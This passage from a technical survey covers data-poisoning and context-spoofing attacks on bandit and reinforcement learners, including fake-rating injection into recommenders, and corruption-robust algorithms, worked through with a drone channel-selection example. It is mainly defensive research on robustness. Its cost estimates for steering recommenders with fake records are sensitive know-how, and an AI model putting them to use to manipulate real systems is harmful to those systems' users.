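The attack is harder when the target always has the maximum loss of 1, because no valid false loss can make another arm look worse than the target. The attacker then also has to lower the target's reported loss. This reduction starts large and shrinks to 0.1 by round 10,000 and 0.03 by round one million. In this test Exp3 chose the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, and the attacker's total change to the losses rose to about 114,000 units. About two-thirds of that came from the other 7.6% of rounds, in which the attacker raised the loss from 0 to 1.

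Ma and Zhou also proved that an attacker who does not know the algorithm, and so has to succeed against every one with a T^a guarantee, must sometimes change the feedback by a total that grows at least as fast as T^a. Their attack matches this rate in the easier case. In the harder case its guaranteed rate is T^((1+a)/2), or T^¾ for Exp3, and whether an attack with a lower rate exists is an open question.

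### False costs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a false reward can affect more than one choice, because the learner also uses it to judge the actions that led to it. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) studies this in Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates, for each action in each state, the immediate cost plus all later costs. It multiplies costs by a discount factor below 1 for each step into the future, so distant costs count for less.

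If an attacker falsifies the cost of a given action in a given state in the same way every time, the learner settles on stable estimates instead of fluctuating. Such attacks have been called "stealthy", although consistency alone would not hide them from a detector. The final estimates differ from the correct ones by at most 1 / (1 − discount factor) times the largest change to any cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, changing every cost by at most 0.05 moves the estimates by at most 0.5.

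This also sets a minimum for the attacker. If the estimates must move by at least 1 before the attacker's preferred policy looks best, the attacker must falsify some cost by at least 0.1. Huang and Zhu call the range below this minimum a robust region, where the attack cannot succeed. The region may be tiny, since a very small falsification can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal estimates.

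The formula's minimum can also be far below what an attacker needs. If the drone's situation never changed, an attacker would have to change each channel's average cost by just over 0.1 to make the second channel look better than the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula guarantees safety only against changes of up to 0.01. The formula also measures the size of each falsification, not the total, so it cannot show whether a Q-learner takes less falsification overall to steer than a bandit learner.

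### Can a real attacker alter every reward?

Most of these results assume the attacker controls every reward the learner receives. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that few real attackers can do this. Someone who wants an app to recommend a particular restaurant cannot rewrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. Many of the earlier attacks also rely on false rewards that can be of any size, but a system that accepts only one to five stars would reject ratings outside that range. Real attackers also have a power the earlier models leave out, since a fake customer can rate any restaurant, including one the app did not recommend that day.

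The objection is weaker in some other settings. Jun and colleagues note that large systems often choose arms, collect rewards and update the learner in separate modules, so an intruder could alter the data as it passes between them. The drone's acknowledgements all cross one radio link. The limit on reward size need not stop an attack either, since the drone's attacker only turned 1s into 0s. The limit matters most when the target is close to the worst possible, as in Ma and Zhou's harder test.

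The attacker in the 2025 paper can only add fake records, each with an arm and a valid reward, which the learner treats as real. A fake failure lowers an arm's average and raises its count, which shrinks UCB's exploration bonus for that arm. Once an arm has enough records and a low enough average, UCB won't choose it for an exponentially long time. With the settings of the paper's main test, an arm with 346 records and a sufficiently low average goes unchosen for about a million rounds.

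The number of fake records needed depends heavily on the target's average reward. Suppose a competitor has 346 genuine records with an average of 0.8. Lowering that average to 0.4 takes 346 fake records of 0, but lowering it to 0.1 takes 2,422. For a target safely above the minimum reward, the number of fakes still grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They converted the ratings to 0s and 1s and targeted the least popular film. The attacker waited until the learner had shown a competing film 346 times, then inserted the fake ratings either all at once or in batches of at most ten. Over a million rounds and 20 repetitions, both versions made UCB choose the target 99.68% of the time. The learner chose other films in about 3,200 rounds, nearly all of which would have come before the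 attack on each film began, since showing nine films 346 times each takes about 3,100 rounds.

The same fake records achieved only 0.02% when inserted at random times. Many probably arrived when the popular films already had far more genuine records, which outweighed the fakes. One can therefore tell little about the fakes' effect from their number without also knowing when they arrived.

A second test used Thompson sampling and ten arms with average rewards from 0.9 down to 0.45. On average, 17.65 fake records were enough to make the learner choose the worst arm 99.99% of the time. The genuine rewards had very little noise, much less than real clicks and ratings, so a few observations were enough to separate the arms.

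The learners in these tests did not filter their data, and they received genuine feedback only on the arm they had chosen. A streaming service also gets genuine plays from listeners who search for a track themselves, and these dilute the fakes. According to the paper, if such feedback keeps arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may need a number of fakes proportional to the horizon. The logarithmic results may therefore greatly understate how many fakes it takes to steer a large streaming service.

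### Poisoned past data

Many systems give a new learner a stock of past data to start from. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, October 2026) studies an attacker who can add fake records to that stock but has no access once the learner is running. It examines how the attacker should divide the fakes between those that make the target look good and those that make its rivals look bad.

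False favourable records for the target lose their effect over time, because genuine results accumulate and pull its average back down. Keeping that average higher by an amount h for T rounds takes a number of favourable records roughly proportional to T × h. Increasing h makes the rivals easier to suppress, because the number of unfavourable records each one needs is proportional to 1/h². The total number of false records is smallest when the attacker uses twice as many to praise the target as to suppress all the rivals together.

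When the learner uses UCB and the target's rating is close to the worst possible, about two-thirds of the fake records must praise the target, and the total number needed grows slightly faster than T^⅔, where T is the number of rounds. With ten arms, a million rounds and the noise setting in the paper's tests, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, including about 82,000 that praise the target. If the target's rating is well above the minimum, the total again grows logarithmically with T, and the attacker needs almost no fake praise.

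Another experiment tested the attack on a larger MovieLens collection, with ratings of at least four stars counted as 1 and the rest as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers rated that highly. Its rivals were the films with the most ratings, and each film started with five genuine records. After the attack, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round it ran, across all repetitions, horizons and numbers of films tested.

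For comparison, another attacker could intervene throughout the run but could only change the rivals' rewards to 0. Over a million rounds, the learner still chose other films nearly half the time. *Glitter*'s average of 0.016 is so close to 0 that UCB needs a huge number of plays to tell it from a film that always fails. In this case, the limit on reward size seriously hinders an attacker who only suppresses rivals.

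At the prices reported in the French study of fake streams, 82,000 fake plays would cost roughly €600 to €1,250. This comparison is rough because a real service would discard some of the plays and probably have more than five genuine records for each item. Zeng, Poon and colleagues note that more genuine data makes an average harder to shift but also reduces the learner's exploration, and they leave the combined effect as an open question.

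### Attacks that start late

Olivieri, Castiglioni and Gatti (2024), in *Delayed Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, examined the opposite case, in which the attack begins after the learner has gathered genuine data. The "delay" is the attacker's late start, and the feedback itself arrives on time. Their attacker knows everything except when the learning began. Against UCB, the attack's success and profitability depend on the round in which it starts, and not knowing when the learning began can greatly change how well the attack works. They derived upper and lower bounds on how often the learner plays the target, and a condition for the attack to succeed.

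In the drone example, an attacker who starts late has to falsify much more feedback. Suppose the drone has already used its first channel 4,000 times and recorded 3,200 successes. The channel's average does not fall to 0.6 until the drone has used it about 1,330 more times and recorded a failure each time. About 80% of those packets really get through, so the attacker must falsify about 1,070 units of feedback, compared with at most 164 for an attacker who starts at the beginning. UCB1's exploration bonuses would make the drone switch somewhat sooner, but the attacker would still have to outweigh thousands of genuine results.

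An attack that begins at slot 9,000, after 8,000 uses of the first channel, has too little time left to succeed. Even if the drone used that channel in all of the last 1,000 slots and recorded only failures, the channel's average would still be about 0.71. If an attacker always starts halfway through the run, doubling the horizon doubles the number of genuine results to outweigh, so the amount of false feedback needed grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its logarithm.

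## How well can a learner do when some of its feedback is false?

No learner can avoid all harm from false feedback. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses about C/2 in reward. Lykouris and colleagues use this example to show that regret must grow at least in proportion to C.

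A good defence should therefore match the ordinary logarithmic regret rate when C is zero, with regret rising slowly as C grows. Ideally it should also work when C is unknown, since a learner can rarely tell how much of its feedback is false. A learner can achieve both against a weak attacker, who acts before the learner draws its arm. Against a strong attacker, who acts afterwards, a learner that does not know C has to give up some performance on clean data.

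### Wider margins for a known budget

Active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB, plays every remaining arm in turn and keeps a margin of error around each arm's average reward. It drops an arm permanently once that arm's whole margin lies below another's. An attacker can make it drop the best arm by falsifying the feedback from the first few rounds, and the number of rounds the attacker must falsify grows only with ln T, where T is the total number of rounds.

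If the designer knows an upper limit on C, Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to each margin, because changes totalling C cannot move an average of n rewards by more than C/n. The best arm then survives with high probability, though the algorithm needs more plays to eliminate the others.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that the same remedy works against a strong attacker, with regret at most of the order of ln T × Σ(1/gap) + KC, where the sum is over the inferior arms. They measure regret on the true rewards, and their C counts only changes to the rewards of arms the learner played.

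With the constants in their proof, the drone's regret is at most about 64 ln(2T²) × 12.8 + 32C, where 12.8 is the sum of 1/gap over its four inferior channels. Over 10,000 slots, the first term alone is about 15,700. The drone would lose only 5,000 by using its worst channel in every slot, so the bound is vacuous even if C is zero. Over a million slots, the bound is about 23,300 + 32C, and the most the drone could lose is 500,000. Choosing at random would lose 280,000, and the bound is lower than that as long as C is below about 8,000. The bound becomes vacuous when C reaches about 14,900, or 0.015 units per slot.

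Designing a learner's margins for a budget of false feedback still gives useful protection. With at most 246 units of false feedback, an attacker could make UCB1 lose about 200,000 packets over a million slots, while a learner with margins designed for that budget would lose at most about 31,100. UCB1's bound on clean data is far lower, at about 1,420, but much of the difference comes from loose constants in the proof.

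The assumed C also adds to the learner's regret when nobody attacks. If the attacker exceeds the assumed C, the algorithm may again drop the best arm permanently.

### A race between fast and slow procedures

To avoid paying for attacks that never come, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T elimination procedures side by side. They call these procedures layers. Each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a layer at random, choosing layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Any leftover probability goes to layer 1.
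2. That layer plays whichever of its remaining arms it has played least, and only that layer learns from the reward.
3. If the layer now has enough evidence to drop an arm, all the faster layers drop it too.
4. If the chosen layer had no arms left, the algorithm instead plays one from the fastest layer that still has some.

Suppose C is 100. Layer 7 runs in one slot out of 128, and a weak attacker cannot know which slots, so on average the layer receives less than one unit of the falsification. Its averages are almost undistorted, and it can overrule faster layers that the attacker has misled. Without an attack, the fast layers find the best arm quickly and the slow ones rarely interfere.

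A slow layer gathers very little data. Layer 7 gets about 78 of 10,000 slots, or 16 for each of the drone's channels, which is too few to tell a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.6. Until the slow layer has enough data, the faster ones can keep playing a bad arm, which may continue for about C/gap² rounds and lose about C/gap in reward. With the proof's additional factor of K, each unit of C adds about 64 to the drone's bound before constants and logarithms.

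In a refined version of the bound, the term for each inferior arm depends only on changes to that arm's rewards and the best arm's. For example, false feedback about the drone's fifth channel does not increase the bound on the drone's loss from using the second.

### Discarding old feedback

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed this multiplication with an algorithm called BARBAR. It divides the run into epochs of increasing length and draws arms at random, with probabilities that stay fixed within each epoch. At the end of an epoch, it estimates each arm's gap from that epoch's feedback alone, then plays each arm in the next epoch roughly in proportion to 1/gap². It plays arms that look bad less often but never drops them, so it can correct its estimate if the attacker has made an arm look worse than it is.

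The effect of false feedback on regret can be estimated in three steps:

1. Suppose a weak attacker spends C′ units in an epoch of N rounds. An arm with a 10% chance of being drawn gets about 10% of the plays and, on average, no more than 10% of the falsification. Its average therefore moves by about C′/N, or at most 2C′/N with high probability.
2. The next epoch can be up to 4K times as long.
3. An error of 2C′/N per round over 4KN rounds costs about 8KC′.

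The bound on regret is the ordinary logarithmic term, with an extra logarithmic factor, plus a corruption term proportional to KC. The corruption term does not depend on the gaps. For the drone, each unit of C now adds about 5 to the bound instead of 64, again before constants and logarithms. Gupta and colleagues also constructed a case in which BARBAR does lose an amount proportional to KC. According to Wang and colleagues, later work removed the factor of K for weak attackers.

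With the constants in the paper, BARBAR's first epoch would last more than 32,000 slots, and during that epoch it uses every channel equally often. A drone with 10,000 slots would never finish the epoch, so it would lose about 2,800 packets, the same as if it chose channels at random. Smaller constants might work well in practice, but the proof would not cover them.

### One algorithm for fixed and arbitrary rewards

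Exp3 can handle arbitrary rewards but tends to do worse than UCB in the long run when each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) developed Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that achieves the best possible rate in both cases, up to constant factors. It doesn't require advance knowledge of which case applies or how long the run will be.

Like Exp3, Tsallis-INF draws arms at random and divides each observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm. As an arm falls behind in estimated loss, Exp3 shrinks its weight exponentially, while Tsallis-INF makes its probability roughly proportional to the inverse square of the shortfall. With fixed loss distributions, an inferior arm's probability in round t is about 1/(gap² × t), or about 0.5% for the drone's second channel at slot 5,000. Over T rounds, the algorithm plays that arm about (ln T)/gap² times, the same rate as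 UCB1.

The proof also works when a limited amount of the feedback is false. Let G be the ordinary bound, roughly Σ(ln T/gap), and let N be the sum, over the inferior arms, of the number of times the learner plays each arm times that arm's gap. Up to constants, regret R is at most √(GN). On clean data N equals R, so R ≤ √(GR), and therefore R ≤ G. With false feedback, N can exceed R by an amount proportional to C. Then R ≤ √(G(R + C)), which limits R to about G + √(GC).

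Zimmert and Seldin's square-root bound is for regret on the corrupted rewards. Converting it to regret on the true rewards can add as much as 2C, which would make it grow linearly in C, like the other bounds. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. All three results assume a weak attacker and a learner that does not know C. C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward in each round.

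| Algorithm | Bound | How regret is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Layered race (Lykouris and colleagues) | KC × Σ(1/gap) + Σ(1/gap) | On corrupted rewards, with high probability |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | KC + Σ(1/gap) | On the arms' true averages, with high probability |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | Σ(1/gap) + √(C × Σ(1/gap)) | On corrupted rewards, on average |

The guarantee in the last row holds on average, which is weaker than holding with high probability because lucky runs can offset very bad ones. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can achieve both the best average regret for fixed distributions and the best high-probability regret for arbitrary rewards.

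In simulations with fixed distributions and average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1 and Exp3. Zimmert and Seldin also tested rewards whose averages shifted over time while the gaps between them stayed the same. In that test, UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret grew only logarithmically. The rewards were real, so the test shows how well Tsallis-INF handles a changing environment, not how well it resists spoofing.

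### Why randomising fails against a strong attacker

All three algorithms rely on randomising, which gives no protection against a strong attacker. For example, if BARBAR has a 2% chance of drawing an arm, a strong attacker can save the budget for those draws and move the arm's average up to 50 times as far as a weak attacker could.

Wang and colleagues prove that a strong attacker can always cause regret proportional to KC, even if the learner knows C. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 0.1 and the others give 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0. A budget of 100 allows 1,000 such changes. After 5,000 rounds, the learner has played at least five of the arms no more than 1,000 times each. If the good arm is one of these, the learner has seen only zeros and has missed at least 400 in reward, or four times the attacker's budget.

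A weak attacker would have to falsify the good arm's reward in every round, whether or not the learner played it. Its budget would run out after 1,000 rounds, and the learner could lose at most 100 in those rounds.

Wider margins still work here because they do not depend on randomness. Their KC term matches the lower limit up to a constant, so the problem is largely solved for a strong attacker with a known budget.

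### When the budget is hidden

A learner that does not know C is in a much worse position. Consider a drone in two situations that look the same to it:

- In the first, nobody attacks. The second channel is best, with a success rate of 0.6, and the first works only 40% of the time. If the drone's regret is R, it uses the first channel at most R/0.2 times, because each use costs 0.2.
- In the second, the first channel really works 80% of the time, but a strong attacker reports half of its successes as failures. The drone sees the same pattern of feedback and makes the same choices. It again uses the first channel at most R/0.2 times on average, and the attacker changes an average of 0.4 each time.

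The attacker therefore needs only about 2R units to keep the drone on an inferior channel for nearly the whole run. If the drone's regret on clean data is 500, a hidden budget of about 1,000 is enough. The attack takes less false feedback against a learner with lower regret on clean data.

Wang and colleagues build on earlier versions of this argument to show that no learner can combine logarithmic regret on clean data with added regret that grows as a fixed power of C, although BARBAR does so against a weak attacker. If a learner's bound has the form T^a + C^b, then b must be at least 1/a. For a learner with regret of order √T on clean data, the added regret must therefore grow at least as fast as C².

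The same paper also gives an algorithm that reaches this limit. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last and allowing for half as much falsification. The early phases allow for enough falsification that the algorithm keeps the best arm. It may drop that arm in a later phase, but only if another arm looks nearly as good, because the phases are long by then and C units of falsification spread over many rounds can hide only a small gap between arms. The resulting regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors.

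For the drone, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 224 + 5C² over 10,000 slots. It exceeds 5,000, the most the drone could lose, once C reaches about 31. Over a million slots, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss once C reaches about 315. The corresponding threshold for the learner that knew C is 14,900, even though that figure includes the proof's constants, which lower it.

Another approach runs about log₂ T copies of a known-budget algorithm, set for budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, while a second bandit algorithm learns which copy to use. One version has a bound of √(KC) × T^⅔, which grows more slowly with C but is worse when C is small. For the drone over a million slots, it raises the value of C at which the guarantee becomes vacuous only from about 315 to 500.

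### Learners that use context

In a linear contextual bandit, d numbers describe each option, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. For the drone, the numbers might include the distance to the ground station and the noise on a channel. The learner estimates the weights by regression and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of options unlike those it has tried. A false reward for an unfamiliar option does the most damage, because the learner has few other observations to offset it.

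He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, limit the damage from false rewards by giving less weight to observations of options the learner is uncertain about. Each observation gets a weight of 1, or of α divided by the learner's uncertainty about the option, whichever is smaller. The algorithm does not need to identify the false rewards. Without weights, an observation's influence on the estimate grows with the uncertainty, and the division cancels this growth. An attacker can then cause a total error of at most αC, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty.

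If the options are separate arms, the uncertainty about an arm starts at 1 and falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the total weight of its observations. With α at 0.1, the first observation gets a weight of 0.1, and observations reach full weight after about 180 plays of that arm. A smaller α gives more protection but slows learning, since the algorithm also discounts genuine feedback.

When C is known, the right choice of α gives regret of order d√T + dC against a strong attacker, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. He et al. measure regret on the true expected rewards, and count toward C only changes to the rewards of options the learner chose.

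When the attacker's budget C is unknown, the designer has to assume a value. Assuming √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds, keeps regret at order d√T as long as the true C is no higher. If C is higher, regret can be linear in T. Assuming a larger budget protects against stronger attacks but raises regret on clean data. He et al. prove that this trade-off is close to the best possible, because an attacker with a budget of order R/d can force linear regret on any learner whose worst-case regret on clean data is R.

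#### Unequal precision and curved rewards

Two papers from 2026 extend these results to harder problems, again for a strong attacker with a known budget. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) covers rewards that follow a curve instead of a straight line, such as the probability of a click, and allows some reports to be more precise than others. A click rate from 10,000 views is more reliable than one from ten, so a learner would normally give it more weight, but an attacker can falsify either. The paper's algorithm uses the extra precision but limits the influence of any one report.

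The bound for Kim and colleagues' algorithm has an extra factor, κ, that is large where the reward curve is nearly flat. They show that this factor can affect the algorithm's actual performance, not only the bound. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and another only 1% of the time. An attacker who can falsify 100 results can turn all of the second option's successes into failures for about 10,000 plays. This can make the learner keep trying the second option for longer, because the failures push its estimate onto the flat part of the curve, where each new observation carries little information. The learner stays uncertain about the option, and its optimism under uncertainty leads it to try the option again. It is not known whether a different algorithm could avoid the factor.

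#### Rewards that also change

In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) study the case where the true rewards may change arbitrarily and a strong attacker also falsifies them. Algorithms for changing rewards usually divide each observation by the probability of the choice, as Exp3 does, so a strong attacker can do disproportionate damage by falsifying only the results of rarely chosen options. A weak attacker gains nothing from the division on average, because the learner seldom chooses those options.

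Di and Gu replace the division with an estimate whose sensitivity does not depend on the inverse probability. For K options described by d numbers, regret on the true rewards is of order √(dT ln K) + dC with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without falsification, and no algorithm can avoid the second. The result extends to continuous sets of options, with regret of order d√T + dC, where the first term is smaller than in the previous best bound by a factor of √d. This extension replaces the continuous set with a finite one whose size grows exponentially with d, so it is impractical unless d is small. Finding an efficient algorithm with the same rate is an open problem.

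### Training a learner against attackers

The algorithms so far protect against any attack within a budget, but that generality worsens their performance. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) instead trained a learner to resist a particular kind of attack. They started with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a neural network trained on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from a record of past choices and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed on a new problem, but it learns from the growing record, so an attacker who falsifies rewards in that record can still mislead it.

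AT-DPT adds an extra stage of training to DPT. Two hundred bandit problems run in parallel, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the network's true rewards, and the network learns to predict the best arm from the falsified records. An oracle supplies the correct answers during training.

The main test used five arms over 500 steps. The arms' average rewards were random values between 0 and 1, with noise of 0.3. Each step had a 40% chance of being attacked, in which case the attacker added a fixed amount, which could differ between arms, to the reward. A penalty discouraged combined shifts of more than 3, measured as the square root of the summed squares. Even within this limit, about 200 attacked steps could add up to 600 units of false feedback, far more than any of the C-based bounds could usefully cover.

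The comparison included tuned versions of two robust algorithms: a form of Thompson sampling and a form of UCB that ignores each arm's highest and lowest rewards. The table shows the regret on true rewards, averaged over ten runs. Choosing arms at random would give an average regret of about 167.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Random shifts | No attack |
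|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT without the extra training | 59.4 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 102.9 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 104.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Against trained attackers, AT-DPT had less than a third of the regret of the best conventional algorithm. The robust versions of Thompson sampling and UCB did only slightly better than the ordinary ones. But against random shifts, AT-DPT had the highest average regret, and on clean data it did worse than Thompson sampling.

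This pattern probably arose because AT-DPT had learned to recognize these attacks. An attacker that always adds the same amount splits an arm's rewards into two groups, one genuine and one shifted. If the shift is several times larger than the noise, a learner trained on many such attacks can identify the genuine rewards. A general-purpose algorithm is not designed around this form of attack.

Tests with adaptive attackers support this explanation. These attackers were transformers that could change their falsification in response to the learner's behaviour. They raised the regret of the original AT-DPT to 88.1, about the same as robust UCB's 85.1. Training against adaptive attackers lowered it to 37.1 but raised regret on clean data to 21.3. The adaptive results varied considerably between runs, so small differences mean little.

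AT-DPT also did well in a linear bandit with ten arms. Each learner faced an attacker trained against it, and AT-DPT's regret was 2.5, compared with 35.4 for a robust version of linear UCB. On clean data AT-DPT did worse, with a regret of 3.9 compared with 2.9. In a small grid game with two goals, AT-DPT collected an average reward of 242 under attack. Natural policy gradient, a standard method, collected 237 against the same attacker, but only after 100 practice episodes in each new game. The extra training again made AT-DPT worse when there was no attack, with a reward of 267 compared with 307 for the original DPT.

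AT-DPT depends on realistic practice problems with correct answers. When the oracle that supplies those answers gave the second-best arm in 30% of steps, its regret in the main test rose from 24.2 to 41.2. AT-DPT also has no proven limit on its losses against an unfamiliar attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe the layered race of Lykouris and colleagues as lacking a practical implementation and did not test it, so their results do not show how AT-DPT compares with algorithms that have a proven limit.

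## What happens when the learner's view of its situation is false?

A false context misleads a learner about the situation it is choosing in, rather than about how well its choice worked, as a false reward does. The learner may immediately pick the wrong arm. It may also credit a true result to the wrong situation, which leaves errors in its records after the false signal has stopped.

### A drone in the wrong place

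Suppose the drone has only two channels and its route crosses a northern and a southern zone. In the north, the first channel delivers 80% of packets and the second delivers 40%. In the south, the rates are reversed. The drone runs a separate copy of UCB1 for each zone. After 1,000 slots in the south, it has used the second channel 900 times, with 720 successes, and the first channel 100 times, with 40 successes.

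A spoofer now convinces the drone that it is in the south when it is in the north. Over the next 1,000 slots, say, the drone again uses the second channel 900 times and the first 100 times. It loses 0.4 of a packet on average each time it uses the second channel, or about 360 packets in total.

The drone also files the results under the south. They add about 360 successes in 900 uses of the second channel and 80 successes in 100 uses of the first. Its records for the south now show a 60% success rate for both channels.

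When the spoofing stops and the drone really reaches the south, it can no longer tell which channel is better there. UCB1's bonus favours the channel with fewer uses, so the drone uses the first channel about 200 times before returning to the second, and loses about 80 more packets. A drone with a fixed rule to use the second channel in the south would have chosen it immediately.

Every acknowledgement in this example is true, so the corruption budget C is zero and designing the learner to resist false rewards does not help.

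If the spoofing never stops, further learning cannot repair the damage. Suppose the drone spends half its time in each zone but its receiver always reports the south. Both channels then work 60% of the time on average, so a drone that relies on the reported position cannot do better. It loses 0.2 of a packet per slot, or 2,000 packets over 10,000 slots.

### Steering a learner through its contexts

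*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker who can change only the context can still make a learner choose from a favoured group of arms in almost every round. The main target is LinUCB, a version of UCB that predicts each arm's reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the context.

The attack exploits the way LinUCB estimates those weights. If the attacker exaggerates the context, an ordinary reward falls below LinUCB's prediction, and LinUCB lowers its estimate for the arm it used. The attacker needs to interfere only when LinUCB is about to choose an unwanted arm. As with false rewards, this happens less often as the estimates for those arms fall.

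With high probability, the number of unwanted choices and the total change to the contexts both stay below limits that grow roughly with the cube of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies these limits by only about 3.4.

The proof assumes that the attacker has all the learner's information and can predict its next choice. The attacker must also know a lower bound on the reward of the favoured arms. The true contexts must be small enough that the exaggerated ones stay within the learner's expected range. Otherwise, a simple range check could expose the attack.

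The proof does not cover learners that randomise, because the attacker cannot be sure what they will choose. Garcelon and colleagues tested two such learners as well, epsilon-greedy and LinTS (a linear form of Thompson sampling). They used simulated data and two sets of ratings, Jester (jokes) and MovieLens (films). The favoured group contained 30% of the arms, and each run lasted a million rounds. The table shows how often each learner chose from that group, without and with the attack.

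| Learner | Simulated data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| LinTS | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

LinTS almost completely resisted the attack on simulated data but not on either set of ratings, so randomising is an unreliable defence. The paper suggests that the attack can fail because a randomising learner sometimes picks an arm the attacker favours while the context is false, and the exaggerated context then lowers the learner's estimate of that arm's reward.

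In another version of the attack, the attacker controls a single user's device, and therefore one context out of 100. This attack cannot always succeed, because some arms look worse than another arm in every context the attacker could invent. In the tests, the attacker tried to make LinUCB choose the worst arm for that user. The most thorough version succeeded in 88% of attempts on simulated data and in more than 99.9% on the ratings.

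The total change to the contexts grew in proportion to the length of the run in these tests, probably because the learner kept receiving unaltered data from the other 99 contexts. It never learned to rate the worst arm as good, so the attacker had to change the context again each time the user visited.

### What it costs to allow for false contexts

*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) gave the first algorithm with a sublinear regret bound against an attacker who adapts false contexts to what the learner does. The context budget, also written C here, is the change to the d numbers that describe each option, summed over all options and rounds.

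If the learner knows the budget C, it can widen LinUCB's margins of error to allow for it. Regret is then at most of order d(C + 1)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. C multiplies √T because the learner allows for C in every margin. The margins shrink only gradually as data accumulate, and their sum over T rounds is of order √T.

If C is unknown, the RobustBandit algorithm tries guesses of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It divides the run into epochs and restarts LinUCB in each one with a single guess. Exp3 uses the rewards to learn which guess works best. The main term in the regret bound rises to √d (C + 1) T^¾.

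These bounds for false contexts are far weaker than the optimal d√T + dC for false rewards, which *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still treats as the standard benchmark. If d is 10, the number of rounds T is a million and the budget C is 100, the bound for false rewards is about 11,000, before constants and logarithms. The bound for false contexts is just over a million, which is more than the learner could lose.

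Ding and colleagues used those values in their experiments, so their theory gave no guarantee for the results. RobustBandit still had consistently lower regret than LinUCB, LinTS and a greedy learner. A variant that never restarted did even better, although it has no proven bound.

Part of the gap may exist because false contexts have been studied so little. Ding and colleagues proved nearly the same bound for false rewards, and later researchers improved only the bound for false rewards. In the proof, a false context affects the learner's estimates much as a false reward does, because an error in an option's description changes the reward it implies by at most the size of the error. Giving less weight to observations of unfamiliar options, which reduced the loss from false rewards to dC, might therefore help with false contexts too. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic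 Linear Contextual Bandits*, knew of no other work on context attacks with a limited budget.

A context attack can also require a much larger budget C than a reward attack. A bandit attacker who forges rewards interferes only when the learner tries an unwanted arm, while a receiver that has accepted a false satellite signal can report a wrong position in every round. If the descriptions of five options are each wrong by just 0.05 for 10,000 rounds, C reaches 2,500, which is too large for any bound that multiplies C by √T to be useful.

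Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped the budget. In their model, each arm is a seller who reports its own context and wants the learner to choose it as often as possible. Ordinary algorithms, including RobustBandit, have linear regret when every seller acts in its own interest, because all the sellers exaggerate until they look equally good.

Under the remedy, the learner compares the rewards expected from a seller's reports with the rewards that followed, and permanently drops a seller whose results fall too far short. Sellers then have a reason to stay close to the truth, and regret grows only with √T. The threat of being dropped would not deter an outside attacker, who could exaggerate a good seller's reports until the learner dropped that seller.

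### Choosing for the worst plausible context

In *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context*, Yang and Ren (2021) study a learner that doesn't know the true context but knows it lies within a given distance of the reported one. They propose two rules for choosing an arm. MaxMinUCB picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward, and MinWD picks the arm with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best arm.

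The two rules can disagree. Suppose the drone is near the boundary and cannot tell which zone it is in, and that reception in the south is now poor on both channels:

| Channel | Success rate in the north | Success rate in the south | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

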